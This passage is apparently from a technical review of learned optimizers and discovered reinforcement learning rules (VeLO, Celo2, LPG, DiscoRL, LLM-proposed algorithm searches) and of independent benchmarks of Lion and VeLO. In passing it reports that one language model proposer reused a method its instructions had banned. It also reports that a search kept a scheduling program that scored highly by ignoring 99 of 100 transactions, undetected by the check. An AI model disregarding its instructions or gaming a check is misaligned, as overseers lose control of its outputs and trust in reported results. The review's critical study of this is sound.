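Distance from the meta-training tasks is consistent with all four cases, but it is hard to measure beforehand, and VeLO also did well on some unfamiliar tasks, such as finding objects in photographs and reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. The designers had included the training of simple learned optimizers among its meta-training tasks, hoping that VeLO could train its successors. Despite this preparation, when they used VeLO to meta-train a new copy of its own design, training diverged after about 500 outer steps, although it did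 succeed in training the simpler 2020 design.

### Celo: less computing and a simpler design

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) asked how much of VeLO's range they could achieve with little meta-training. They meta-trained for 24 hours on a single GPU, using only four tasks. In each task, a network with one hidden layer classified 8 × 8 pixel images.

Celo separates the direction of an update from the schedule. A tiny network computes a change for every weight, and an LSTM multiplies all the changes by the same number. The LSTM receives only the loss and the progress of training, not statistics about individual tensors, which can look very different in an unfamiliar model. The designers first meta-train the tiny network alone, then freeze it and train the LSTM. They also use task augmentation, with scale factors from 0.001 to 1,000.

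To save computation, they estimate the outer gradient with persistent evolution strategies. This method updates ω after short segments of a run and keeps a running total of the random changes to account for their effects in later segments.

They tested Celo on 17 new tasks of 2,000 steps each. The score for each run was the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by Celo's final loss, so a score above 1 means Celo beat Adam. They averaged only the middle half of the scores to limit the influence of outliers.

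| Version | Final-loss score |
|---|---|
| Celo | 1.20 |
| Without task augmentation | 1.07 |
| With Adam in place of the tiny network | 1.06 |
| Without the learned schedule | 0.99 |
| With both parts trained together | 0.89 |
| Smaller VeLO design, with task augmentation | 1.00 |

Celo also reached Adam's final loss in fewer steps, with an average speedup of 1.86. The smaller VeLO design, which Moudgil and colleagues had meta-trained on the same four tasks, averaged 0.81. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Celo's design makes better use of a small compute budget, but it doesn't show that Celo beats the VeLO that took 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train.

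Training both parts of Celo together made it overfit to the four tasks. Dividing the work restricts what each part can learn, which partly made up for the lack of task diversity. Celo's schedules still included warm-up and decay that nobody had programmed, and they adapted to the planned length of training.

### Celo2: hand-designed parts return

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (February 2026) cut meta-training to 4.5 GPU-hours on the same four tasks. They removed the learned schedule, which they blame for Celo's failure on large models. The user now tunes the learning rate, which a standard schedule raises at the start and then lowers along a cosine curve.

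The tiny network still outputs a change for each weight, but hand-designed steps then process it. Newton–Schulz orthogonalization, borrowed from Muon, adjusts the whole matrix of changes to keep a few directions from dominating. Celo2 then rescales the matrix to a fixed overall size, so the learned network has no control over how far the weights move. Celo2 also brings back ordinary weight decay and uses AdamW instead of the learned network for some weights, such as biases and the tables that represent words.

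| | VeLO | Celo | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | about 4,000 TPU-months | 24 GPU-hours | 4.5 GPU-hours |
| Meta-training tasks | randomly generated, many kinds | four small image tasks | the same four |
| Step size | learned for each tensor | one learned schedule | tuned by the user |
| Direction of the update | learned | learned | learned, then orthogonalized; AdamW for some weights |

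With these changes, Celo2 stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks, and beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW. Limited compute kept that run to about 10 tokens per weight, half as many as the smaller language models got. On an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It roughly matched AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

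Moudgil and colleagues also measured the contribution of several parts by training a language model with 30 million weights, using a version of Celo2 without orthogonalization or AdamW. The model's loss was 3.81, rising to 4.42 without task augmentation and to 3.96 without the rescaling. This simpler version also trained a model with 124 million weights stably, so the learned rule can work without the two borrowed parts. Adding them improved the results, even when the rule was meta-trained without them.

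Celo2 therefore works on much larger models than VeLO partly because its learned network controls less of the optimization. VeLO had to learn when to take large and small steps, and what it learned was tied to the models and run lengths in its meta-training. Celo2's step sizes are instead set by people and by formulas that already work at scale.

One variant of Celo2 orthogonalizes the learned network's output, whereas the tested version of Muon orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient. The two are otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates what the learned network adds. On the model with 124 million weights, the final losses were 3.35588 for the variant and 3.35636 for Muon. The variant was ahead for most of the run, but the final gap of 0.0005 could easily be chance. The standard version of Celo2 finished behind Muon, at 3.36785. Celo2 also needs about five times the memory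 of the weights alone, compared with three times for Adam, because it stores more running averages.

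## Experiments on reinforcement learning rules, with and without language models

Lion, VeLO and Celo2 all take a given loss and determine only how the weights change in response to its gradient. In reinforcement learning, the loss is also a design choice, because the environment gives rewards but no correct answers, and the algorithm has to turn those rewards into targets for a network. An outer loop that searches for this part of the algorithm can change what the learner predicts and the targets it trains toward, as well as how far each update moves the weights.

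### Values and bootstrapping

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then continues to act well. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Temporal-difference learning adjusts the estimate after every step by moving Q(s, a) towards the target

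Y = r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where r is the reward the agent just received and s′ is the state it reached. If r = 0, γ = 0.9 and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10, the target is 9, so an estimate of 7 moves up. Because the target depends partly on the learner's own estimates, researchers call this bootstrapping. It lets an agent learn before an episode is over, but an error in one estimate can spread to others.

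DQN, a 2013 algorithm that learned to play Atari games, trains a network by gradient descent on (Q(s, a) − Y)². It computes the target Y with an older copy of the network to keep Y steadier.

### Evolving the loss function

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) used regularized evolution to search for the loss function. Each candidate program is a graph of up to 20 operations, including arithmetic, simple statistics and neural networks. The graph takes the state, action, reward, next state and γ, and returns one number for gradient descent to minimize. A mutation replaces one operation with a random one. The search evaluated some 20,000 programs in about 72 hours on 300 processors. Each program had to train an agent to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole) before it moved on to harder tasks. The score was the agent's average reward over all of training,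 which favoured fast learners.

Starting from random programs and training on CartPole and a moon-landing task, the search recovered the DQN loss exactly. With CartPole alone, it found the same formula without the discount factor γ. Both versions reached the maximum score on their own training tasks, so selection on CartPole apparently did not favor keeping the discount. Chalmers had seen the same effect when training on a single task produced rules that suited only that task.

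Even from a random start, the evolutionary search only had to discover what Q should predict and how to build the target from the available parts. The surrounding code already chose the action with the highest Q, stored past experience, kept the older copy of the network and ran gradient descent on whatever loss the program returned.

When Co-Reyes and colleagues used DQN as a warm start instead, the final training score was 40% higher. One of the resulting rules, DQNReg, has the loss

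0.1·Q(s, a) + (Q(s, a) − Y)²

For a fixed target, this loss is lowest when Q is 0.05 below Y. Each target includes other estimates that are also too low, so the shortfall accumulates to as much as 0.05/(1 − γ), or 5 when γ = 0.99. In the experiments, DQNReg underestimated values considerably and never converged to the true ones. It still matched or beat DQN on all the training and test tasks in the comparison. An agent only needs to rank its actions correctly, and a similar shortfall for every action doesn't change the ranking.

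The extra term counteracts DQN's known tendency to overestimate values. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance, and bootstrapping passes the error on. Researchers had already designed Double DQN to address this. Co-Reyes and colleagues also tested DQNReg on four Atari games, although the search that found it had used only small tasks without images. It scored highest on all four. On Road Runner, for example, it scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for DQN and 44,127 for Double DQN. The baseline scores came from earlier papers, and four games are a small sample.

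### Predictions with no assigned meaning

In DQN and its evolved variants, the agent acts on the network's outputs as if they were values. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left the meaning of the predictions open. Their agents output action probabilities and, for every state, a vector y of 30 numbers that nobody had told them how to use. The update rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM that reads a stretch of experience backwards. At each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, a signal for the end of an episode, the probability of the action taken, and the vectors for the current and next states. It returns a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ, and the agent's weights change in the direction

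π̂ · ∇ log π(a|s) − α_y · ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

The first term makes the action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second pulls the agent's prediction towards ŷ, using KL to measure how far apart the two vectors are. LPG doesn't take the states themselves as input, so it can train agents in any kind of environment.

The vector y is useless at first. It can improve behavior only if LPG learns both what y should represent and how to use it in computing π̂. Training strongly favored learning this because agents updated every 20 steps, while most episodes lasted from 20 to 2,000 steps. Without a prediction of what came later, LPG could not credit an action for a distant reward.

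The outer loop used meta-gradients, backpropagating through the agent's own updates to calculate how a change in LPG would have affected later reward. VeLO was trained without meta-gradients because of their problems over long runs, and LPG's outer loop backpropagated through only a limited number of updates at a time. Meta-training ran 960 agents in parallel on 15 toy environments. In most, agents collected objects on a grid. In the rest, the first action of an episode determined a reward that arrived only at the end.

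Oh and colleagues found that some entries of y were high near rewards and lower farther away, much like a value function. A small network could predict the true values from y almost as accurately as from ordinary temporal-difference estimates at the same discount factor. It could also predict the values for shorter horizons, which a single value estimate does not contain. Under LPG's updates, two different random starting vectors converged to almost the same values, though nothing in the design guarantees this. A version that received an ordinary value function and had to learn only how to update the policy did much worse on the training environments.

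Meta-training never rewarded LPG for accurate predictions, so this is good evidence that selection for reward can favour value-like predictions and bootstrapping. However, LPG's inputs made the result more likely, because they included the three quantities that a temporal-difference target combines: the reward, the discount factor and the prediction for the next state. Meta-training also tended to become unstable unless Oh and colleagues added several aids, including penalties on large targets and a learning rate chosen separately for each environment.

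LPG's meta-training did not include Atari, but its agents exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games. Overall, it still performed worse than A2C, a standard hand-designed method. The number of games above human level rose as meta-training included more toy environments, and environments with delayed rewards helped most.

In 2022, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* described attempts to discover reinforcement learning algorithms with minimal prior structure as so far unsuccessful. It searched a narrower family of algorithms that includes PPO, a widely used hand-designed one, and then presented a formula based on lessons from the trained rule.

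### DiscoRL: the same idea at scale

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) returned to the less restricted approach in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*. Their system, DiscoRL, trains a large population of agents, each in its own environment, with one shared update rule. The rule is a neural network that they call the meta-network, and it starts with random weights. One round of discovery has four steps:

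1. Each agent acts in its environment and outputs action probabilities along with predictions that have no preset meaning.
2. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and returns a target for the action probabilities and another for the predictions.
3. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards these targets.
4. The outer loop measures how well the updated agents perform and uses meta-gradients to adjust the meta-network.

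To illustrate the fourth step, suppose an agent presses a button with probability 0.2, earns a reward of 1 per press, and moves halfway to its target in each update. If the meta-network sets a target of 0.4, the probability becomes 0.3. A target of 0.5 would have made it 0.35, so raising the target by 0.1 raises the average reward by 0.05. The slope of the average reward with respect to the target is therefore 0.5, and backpropagation carries this slope from the target to the weights of the meta-network.

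The meta-network must produce targets that work for many different agents. After discovery, its weights stay fixed, and it is used to train new agents from scratch in other environments. DiscoRL differs in this way from agents such as RL², in which the same network both acts and learns through its memory.

DiscoRL's designers also gave the agent an ordinary value estimate trained on temporal-difference targets, which *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) describes in detail. DiscoRL therefore did not need to reinvent value functions, which LPG had done. It learns open-ended predictions in addition to this standard estimate.

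The first version, Disco57, was discovered on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. This measure averages the middle half of the games' scores, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. The test used new agents on the same games, so the score shows how well the rule performs on the tasks used to discover it.

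Tests on other environments are more informative about generalization. Oh and colleagues tried Disco57 on ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and on the three-dimensional tasks of DMLab-30. They also tested it on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which look and play very differently from Atari. It performed well across these environments and worked for agents with many more weights than those in the discovery runs. The researchers then added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the discovery environments, for a total of 103, and obtained a stronger rule, Disco103. Performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of those environments and with the amount of experience. Chalmers, VeLO's predecessor and LPG had all shown the same trend on simpler problems.

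Analysis showed that the open-ended predictions identify events over moderate timescales. Some anticipate large rewards, and others anticipate the entropy of the agent's future policy, or how undecided it will be between actions. A standard value function combines all future reward into one number and contains no information about future indecision. Oh and colleagues therefore describe the predictions as having novel semantics. Selection had found quantities that help agents learn but that people do not normally train them to predict.

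### Outside tests of DiscoRL

Disco103's weights are public, so others have been able to test it. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026), an independent researcher, trained small agents with Disco103 and with DQN on six standard tasks, for four million decisions each. Disco103 did better on two Atari games, Qbert and Seaquest, and DQN did better on the other four tasks. On Breakout, one of the games used to discover Disco103, its agents scored 1.55, barely above the 1.42 that agents reached with a randomly initialized meta-network, while DQN reached 9.18. These agents were much smaller than the ones in the *Nature* paper, had far less experience and read the console's memory instead of its screen. The result is consistent with the original scores, but it suggests that they depend on the type of agent and the length of training.

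Gaspard also repeated the discovery procedure on a small budget, using 16 games whose workings were random neural networks. The resulting rule trained better agents than its random starting point on all 26 games tested, though DQN did better on most of them. Discovery used about 225 million steps of agent experience, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. This was a single run, but it shows that the procedure can turn a random meta-network into a working update rule without human-designed games or the computing resources of a large laboratory.

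The meta-network has a memory that persists through an agent's whole training. In Luo's tests on a simple catching game, Disco103 still worked when rewards were multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but it failed for multipliers below 1 when Luo reset the memory to zero after every update. The memory evidently helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, which the designers had not programmed it to do. In another experiment, Luo reversed the effects of the actions partway through training. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, but the advantage disappeared once both kept the same amount of past experience for reuse. Stale data had held DQN back, so the original comparison was weak evidence about the update rules.

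### Language models as proposers

Meta-gradients need enormous amounts of experience, and evolution with random mutations needs thousands of full training runs. A language model can propose sensible changes to code, so a search may need far fewer candidates. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compares this approach with training a neural network as the rule, training a second network to imitate the first, and fitting a formula to the trained network. It tests these methods on four learned components of reinforcement learning, including LPG and a learned replacement for part of PPO.

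The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found effective algorithms with few evaluations, provided it started from a good algorithm. Imitation by a second network sometimes improved performance without extra experience. Formulas worked poorly for rules with memory or many inputs. The researchers left out direct evolution of formulas because it needed too much computing, so the study does not compare a language model with random mutation given equal resources.

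*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz et al., 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to games such as poker, in which players have hidden information. One starting point was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). For every action at each decision point, CFR keeps a running total of regret, which measures how much better the player would have done by always taking that action. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive regrets. For example, totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. The final strategy is an average of the strategies from all the rounds.

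The researchers divided CFR into three pieces of code, one to accumulate regrets, one to turn them into a strategy and one to average the strategies. The population began with CFR+, an improved version that resets negative regret totals to zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then repeatedly rewrote the code, with instructions to reduce exploitability, the average amount players could gain by switching to their best responses. Fitness was the exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small games.

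The winning program, VAD-CFR, was among the top three on all 18 games in the final comparison and had the lowest exploitability on 15. Fourteen of the games were not used in the search. The program adds several mechanisms to CFR+, and Li and colleagues measured their importance by removing them. The figures below are typical multiples of VAD-CFR's exploitability, calculated from the team's logarithmic scores.

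| Change to VAD-CFR | On the four search games | On the other games |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking of how much regrets fluctuate | 7 times | 1.07 times |
| No boosting of new regrets | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| No prediction of coming regrets | about 11 million times | 8 times |
| No delay before averaging begins | about 180,000 times | 100 times |
| Only the three main mechanisms kept | 6 times | 0.76 times |

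Tracking volatility, the mechanism that gave VAD-CFR its name, hardly mattered outside the search games. The simplified program in the last row keeps the delay, the prediction, and a rule that quickly forgets negative regrets. It did worse than VAD-CFR on the search games but better on the others. The language model had therefore added complexity that suited those four games, much as the Lion search had overfitted to its proxy tasks. The most important mechanism leaves the first 500 rounds out when averaging strategies. That is half of the 1,000 rounds on which fitness depended, so the number may not suit runs of other lengths.

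### A search that banned the standard methods

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to stop the language model from returning algorithms it already knew. They banned temporal-difference errors, bootstrapped values and actor-critic designs, in which one part of the agent acts and another estimates values. Their instructions to the model also ruled out Q-learning, policy gradients, imitation learning and cross-entropy methods.

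Each candidate was a complete training program for a fixed policy network. The language model either rewrote one major component of a program or combined two programs, and the search favored pairs with dissimilar code. To score a candidate, the researchers trained 25 agents, five on each of five tasks, and recorded each agent's best performance at any point in training. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs. The researchers ran the search for ten generations, twice with GPT-5.2 and twice with Claude 4.5 Opus.

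The final fitness was 0.65 to 0.69 with GPT-5.2 and 0.37 to 0.47 with Claude. The best program from each GPT-5.2 run was then tuned and tested on ten tasks, five of them new. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Task | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| LunarLander | 250.1 (DQN) | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| Acrobot | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
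| HalfCheetah | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer (new) | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Walker2d (new) | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |

An evolved program came first on three of the ten tasks, both evolved programs tied with standard algorithms on two, and a standard algorithm came first on the other five. Each score is the best from its training run, and the evolved programs often got worse afterwards.

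Both programs learn a model of the environment and use it to look a few steps ahead. CG-FPD samples many action sequences, predicts their results and scores them. It then resamples near the best ones and trains the policy to copy their first actions. The resampling step is the cross-entropy method, which the instructions had banned by name. Copying a planner's actions is also close to imitation learning. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their search recombined existing mechanisms and did not find a fundamentally new form of update.

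CG-FPD's planner is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it searches for options that score well on an explicit objective. That objective adds a bonus to the task's reward when the model predicts that the episode will continue. In MountainCar, reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode early, so the bonus works against the task, although CG-FPD had the best score there. The planner runs only during training, and the finished agent acts through an ordinary network. A search over learning algorithms can evidently return one that contains internal search, but this language model's training text presumably described many such planners.

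### What rediscovery means when the proposer has read the literature

In the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, mutations were random, so the program could become temporal-difference learning only because selection kept some changes and discarded others. The designers' knowledge entered through the operations, the inputs and the surrounding code, which a reader can list and judge. Nobody can list and judge what a language model has learned from its training text, so if it rediscovers a published rule, selection may have contributed little. Real and colleagues sampled random programs for AutoML-Zero to estimate how likely a result was by chance, but nobody can make that estimate for a language model's proposal.

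Sygkounas and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the proposer matters. They used the same selection method with both language models, but fitness was far higher with GPT-5.2 than with Claude. The size of this gap is uncertain because they did only two runs with each model. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three language-model search methods 40 times each on several optimization tasks. On one task, the method with the worst expected result from a single run had the best expected result when they took the best of 40 runs.

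Several of the winning programs in *RLDISCOVER* (2026) stay close to known algorithms. They add a known mechanism early in training and then gradually remove it, so that by the end they are identical to the standard rule. Such a result can be useful in practice, because a better schedule for a familiar rule may save training time, but it provides little evidence about which rules selection would have produced from simpler parts.

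A ban on known mechanisms doesn't solve the problem. CG-FPD shows that a language model might not obey it. Even a model that obeyed could draw on the rest of the literature, and the two winning programs used learned models and planning, which people have studied for decades. The ban also rules out the result that would matter most here, because a search that excludes temporal-difference learning cannot show whether selection favours it. The experiment does show that programs without value functions can compete with standard algorithms on some small tasks. When Sygkounas and colleagues added a value estimate to CG-FPD's planner, its scores fell on all three reported tasks but varied less between runs.

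Selection still shapes the outcome even when a language model trained on the literature proposes the programs. VAD-CFR's extra mechanisms made a large difference on the four games that determined its fitness and little on the others. Oved and colleagues found a more extreme case in a search for programs that schedule database transactions. The top program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction out of 100 and ignoring the rest. The automatic check did not detect the omission, so selection kept the program for its high score.

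To measure how much selection adds to the score, one could ask the same language model for an equal number of independent proposals, with no selection between them, and compare the best with the result of the full search. This comparison could not, however, show that a rule was new to the model. LPG is better evidence than any of the language-model searches on whether selection on reward leads to value-like predictions, because its update rule began as a network with random weights.

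## Independent tests of Lion and VeLO, and what practice has adopted

Other groups have since tested Lion and VeLO, and found smaller advantages than their discoverers reported, or none.

### Why comparisons of optimizers mislead

Papers on new optimizers often report that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, trace much of this advantage to poorly tuned baselines. Many of the papers used AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights by changing only the learning rate in that recipe. A new optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as the GPT-3 baseline but no faster than well-tuned AdamW.

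Giving Lion and AdamW the same settings is not fair either. On the smallest model in the study, AdamW worked best with a learning rate of 0.008. Lion worked best at 0.001 to 0.002, and at 0.008 it learned very little, ending with a loss of 7.83 instead of 3.55. Lion also needs much stronger weight decay, about 0.6 compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

Comparing two optimizers partway through training can also mislead, because their loss curves can cross during the long decline in the learning rate that usually ends training. Finally, most tests use small models, and an advantage there may shrink as models grow.

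Wen and colleagues tried to avoid these problems when comparing eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, until no further change helped. For the larger runs they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale, and for the largest model they extrapolated those values with a fitted formula. Training data ranged from 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, to eight times that.

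They define speedup as how many times as much data AdamW needs to reach the same loss as another optimizer. For example, Muon reached a loss of 3.296 on the smallest model with 10 billion tokens. AdamW reached 3.322 with the same data and 3.262 with twice as much, so it would have needed roughly a third more data to match Muon, which makes Muon's speedup about 1.3.

### Lion against a well-tuned AdamW

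The table gives final losses on held-out text for the shortest and longest runs at three model sizes.

| Weights | Tokens | AdamW | Lion | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2 billion | 3.529 | 3.552 | 3.464 |
| 130 million | 21 billion | 3.262 | 3.252 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 3.264 | 3.268 | 3.224 |
| 300 million | 48 billion | 3.043 | 3.046 | 3.032 |
| 520 million | 10 billion | 3.110 | 3.108 | 3.073 |
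| 520 million | 85 billion | 2.913 | 2.915 | 2.900 |

AdamW had a lower loss than Lion in nine of the twelve combinations of model size and data, Lion had a lower loss in two, and they tied in one. Muon beat both in all twelve. Wen and colleagues put Lion's slowdown relative to AdamW at no more than 5%, although the losses in the first row suggest nearer 10% for that run. They also found that Lion's disadvantage grew with model size, but they did not use Lion to train the 1.2-billion-weight model.

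"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", which introduced Lion, reported a similar result for its largest language models, where Lion reached the same perplexity as Adafactor. The independent result confirms the weakest of that paper's findings more than it refutes Lion.

Other rules that treat each weight separately did only slightly better, with an average speedup over AdamW below 1.2 after tuning. Rules that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, such as Muon and SOAP, reached about 1.3 on models of up to 520 million weights, with a maximum of 1.4. At 1.2 billion weights, the speedup of both fell to about 1.1, no better than NAdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at that size, but it averaged 67.0% on ten language tasks, compared with 67.2% for AdamW.

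Wen and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion weights. The predicted difference is only about 0.002, but the formulas missed the measured losses by 0.003 to 0.005 on average, so they are too imprecise to show which optimizer would do better at that size.

### Batch size and tuning

Lion looks worse in some other benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights and varied the batch size. They expected sign-based rules such as Lion to do poorly with 16,000 tokens per batch, because the sign of a gradient is sensitive to noise. With 131,000 tokens per batch, Lion improved greatly and beat AdamW in the shortest runs. With 262,000, it finished in a close group just behind the two leading optimizers.

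Batch size matters so much to a sign rule because it affects how often the gradient has the correct sign. Suppose the noise in one weight's gradient follows a bell curve and is typically four times as large as the true slope. The gradient then has the correct sign about 60% of the time. A batch 16 times as large cuts the noise to a quarter, which raises that figure to 84%. A sign rule takes a full step whether or not the sign is correct, so it wastes far more of its movement when batches are small. Lion's averaging over past gradients reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

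Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, which should suit Lion, as large batches of images had in the original tests.

The two studies also disagree about the best optimizer. Semenov and colleagues rank two optimizers above Muon: AdEMAMix, which adds a slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which corrects for gradient noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that small batches helped these two because both reduce noise. That explanation is doubtful for MARS, which did badly with small batches in Semenov and colleagues' tests and improved with larger ones. Differences in tuning may explain more of the disagreement. On models of comparable size, Wen and colleagues found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models.

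*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which compared 24 optimizers, reports the least favorable result for Lion. With 1-billion-weight models and short stretches of text, Lion reached a perplexity of 17.02 and AdamW reached 14.48. The gap in loss is 0.16, seven times the largest gap in the tables of Wen and colleagues.

Li and colleagues turned off weight decay and gradient clipping in this test to isolate each optimizer's basic rule. The lack of decay probably explains little of the gap, though it seems unfair to Lion, which works best with strong decay. When Wen and colleagues turned off decay in short runs of their smallest model, Lion's loss rose by 0.018 and AdamW's by 0.016. The learning rate may matter more. For a model with 130 million weights, Li and colleagues settled on 0.0002 for Lion, at most a fifth of the best values in Wen and colleagues' study. Such a low rate could reflect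 smaller batches, which would also hurt Lion, or a less thorough search.

A second set of tests restored decay and clipping and used texts of 32,000 tokens. Lion did worse than AdamW on all eight combinations of model size and architecture. At 1 billion weights, the gaps ranged from very small (20.38 against 20.33) to clear (20.26 against 18.90).

Lion did have practical advantages. At 1 billion weights, its update took 12.5 milliseconds per step, compared with 18.6 for AdamW, and it used half as much optimizer memory. Its tolerance of a poorly chosen learning rate varied by setting. In one setting with a starting rate of 0.0001, making the rate five times higher or lower raised perplexity by at most 0.7%. In the study by Wen and colleagues, where Lion ran at 0.002, doubling the rate ruined the run.

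*OmniOpt* also compares Lion with AdamW on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Lion's accuracy was higher than AdamW's on a vision transformer (74.6% against 72.2%), slightly lower on ResNet-50, and lower on a third type of network (79.6% against 83.6%). The search that found Lion included vision transformers among its proxy tasks, and Lion's clearest gains in its original tests were also on vision transformers. These are single results on a small dataset, but they suggest that part of Lion's advantage is specific to the kind of model on which the search selected it.

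### VeLO on four outside workloads

If VeLO's speedups on its developers' own 83 small tasks carried over to new problems, they could eventually save more compute than its meta-training used. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested this on four tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. They compared VeLO with three relatives of Adam and two forms of momentum, all with default settings.

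The table shows the losses after a fixed number of steps, with the best of the five hand-designed optimizers beside VeLO.

| Task | Training: best other | Training: VeLO | Validation: best other | Validation: VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ad clicks | 0.1220 | 0.1229 | 0.1237 | 0.1240 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.2692 | 0.2804 | 0.2850 | 0.2851 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 0.0470 | 0.1046 | 1.6345 | 1.5017 |
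| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0165 | 0.0153 | 0.0462 | 0.0522 |

VeLO had the lowest training loss only on molecules, where it also had the highest validation loss of all six optimizers. On ImageNet the pattern was reversed. VeLO's meta-training rewarded low training loss, so the outer loop did not select for VeLO's good validation result on ImageNet.

Rezk and colleagues also measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target score. Adam reached the training target on all four tasks within the time limit, while VeLO reached it only on molecules, taking 13,215 seconds to Adam's 9,277. VeLO did much better on validation targets, reaching three of the four in time. Its overall speed score there was higher than that of any hand-designed optimizer (0.71, against 0.49 for NAdamW, where 1 means fastest on every task). Rezk and colleagues suggest that being slow helped VeLO because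 some of the models were memorizing their training data, and taking fewer steps within the time limit had an effect like stopping early. Their conclusion that VeLO does not train faster therefore holds for training loss, which VeLO was built to reduce, but is too strong for validation.

The third finding is that VeLO's results depend on the planned length of training, the one number a user must supply. Rezk and colleagues gave VeLO either the full number of steps that would fit in the time limit or 75% of it. With the shorter plan, VeLO reached the training target for ad clicks but missed the one for molecules. With the full plan, it did the opposite. They conclude that this setting needs tuning for each problem, contrary to the original claim. But the hand-designed Adam variants also need a planned length for their learning-rate schedules, and in these tests those schedules ended at about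 75% of the allowed steps. VeLO's shorter plan is therefore arguably the fairer comparison. With that plan, VeLO had the best validation speed but still did poorly on training speed.

The baselines were untuned, which favoured VeLO, so its losses are stronger evidence against it. However, the tests covered only four tasks, none of which involved a language model. They also do not contradict VeLO's results on its own 83 tasks, and show only that similar gains did not appear on larger and less familiar ones.

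This largely agrees with the limits that VeLO's developers had reported, including worse results as runs approached 200,000 steps. VeLO's training loss was furthest behind on ImageNet, the longest of the four workloads at 150,000 steps. That is consistent with their warning, although one task can't establish the cause.

### What laboratories use

AdamW was still the usual choice for training large language models when most of these comparisons took place. Wen and colleagues cite technical reports on DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models as evidence that laboratories had not widely adopted newer optimizers. They name one exception, Kimi K2, a 2025 model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained with a variant of Muon. These reports date from 2024 and 2025, so they do not show what laboratories chose for the strongest models of late 2026.

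Lion's best-documented use in a product is still Google's search-ad system. Li and colleagues recommend Lion for low-compute exploratory runs where some loss of quality is acceptable, and AdamW as the default. None of the three language-model benchmarks includes VeLO or any other optimizer whose update rule is a trained neural network.

A laboratory's choice of optimizer is only indirect evidence of the optimizer's quality. AdamW users can draw on years of advice about its settings, and a failed large run wastes a great deal of money, so a slightly better optimizer may not be worth the risk. A laboratory may also choose an optimizer because of its memory use or because existing software supports it. But inertia is unlikely to fully explain Lion's limited adoption. According to Wen and colleagues, pretraining accounted for more than 95% of DeepSeek V3's training cost, so a reliable twofold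 speedup would have been very valuable. Moonshot's use of Muon also shows that a laboratory will change optimizers for a large run if it expects enough benefit.

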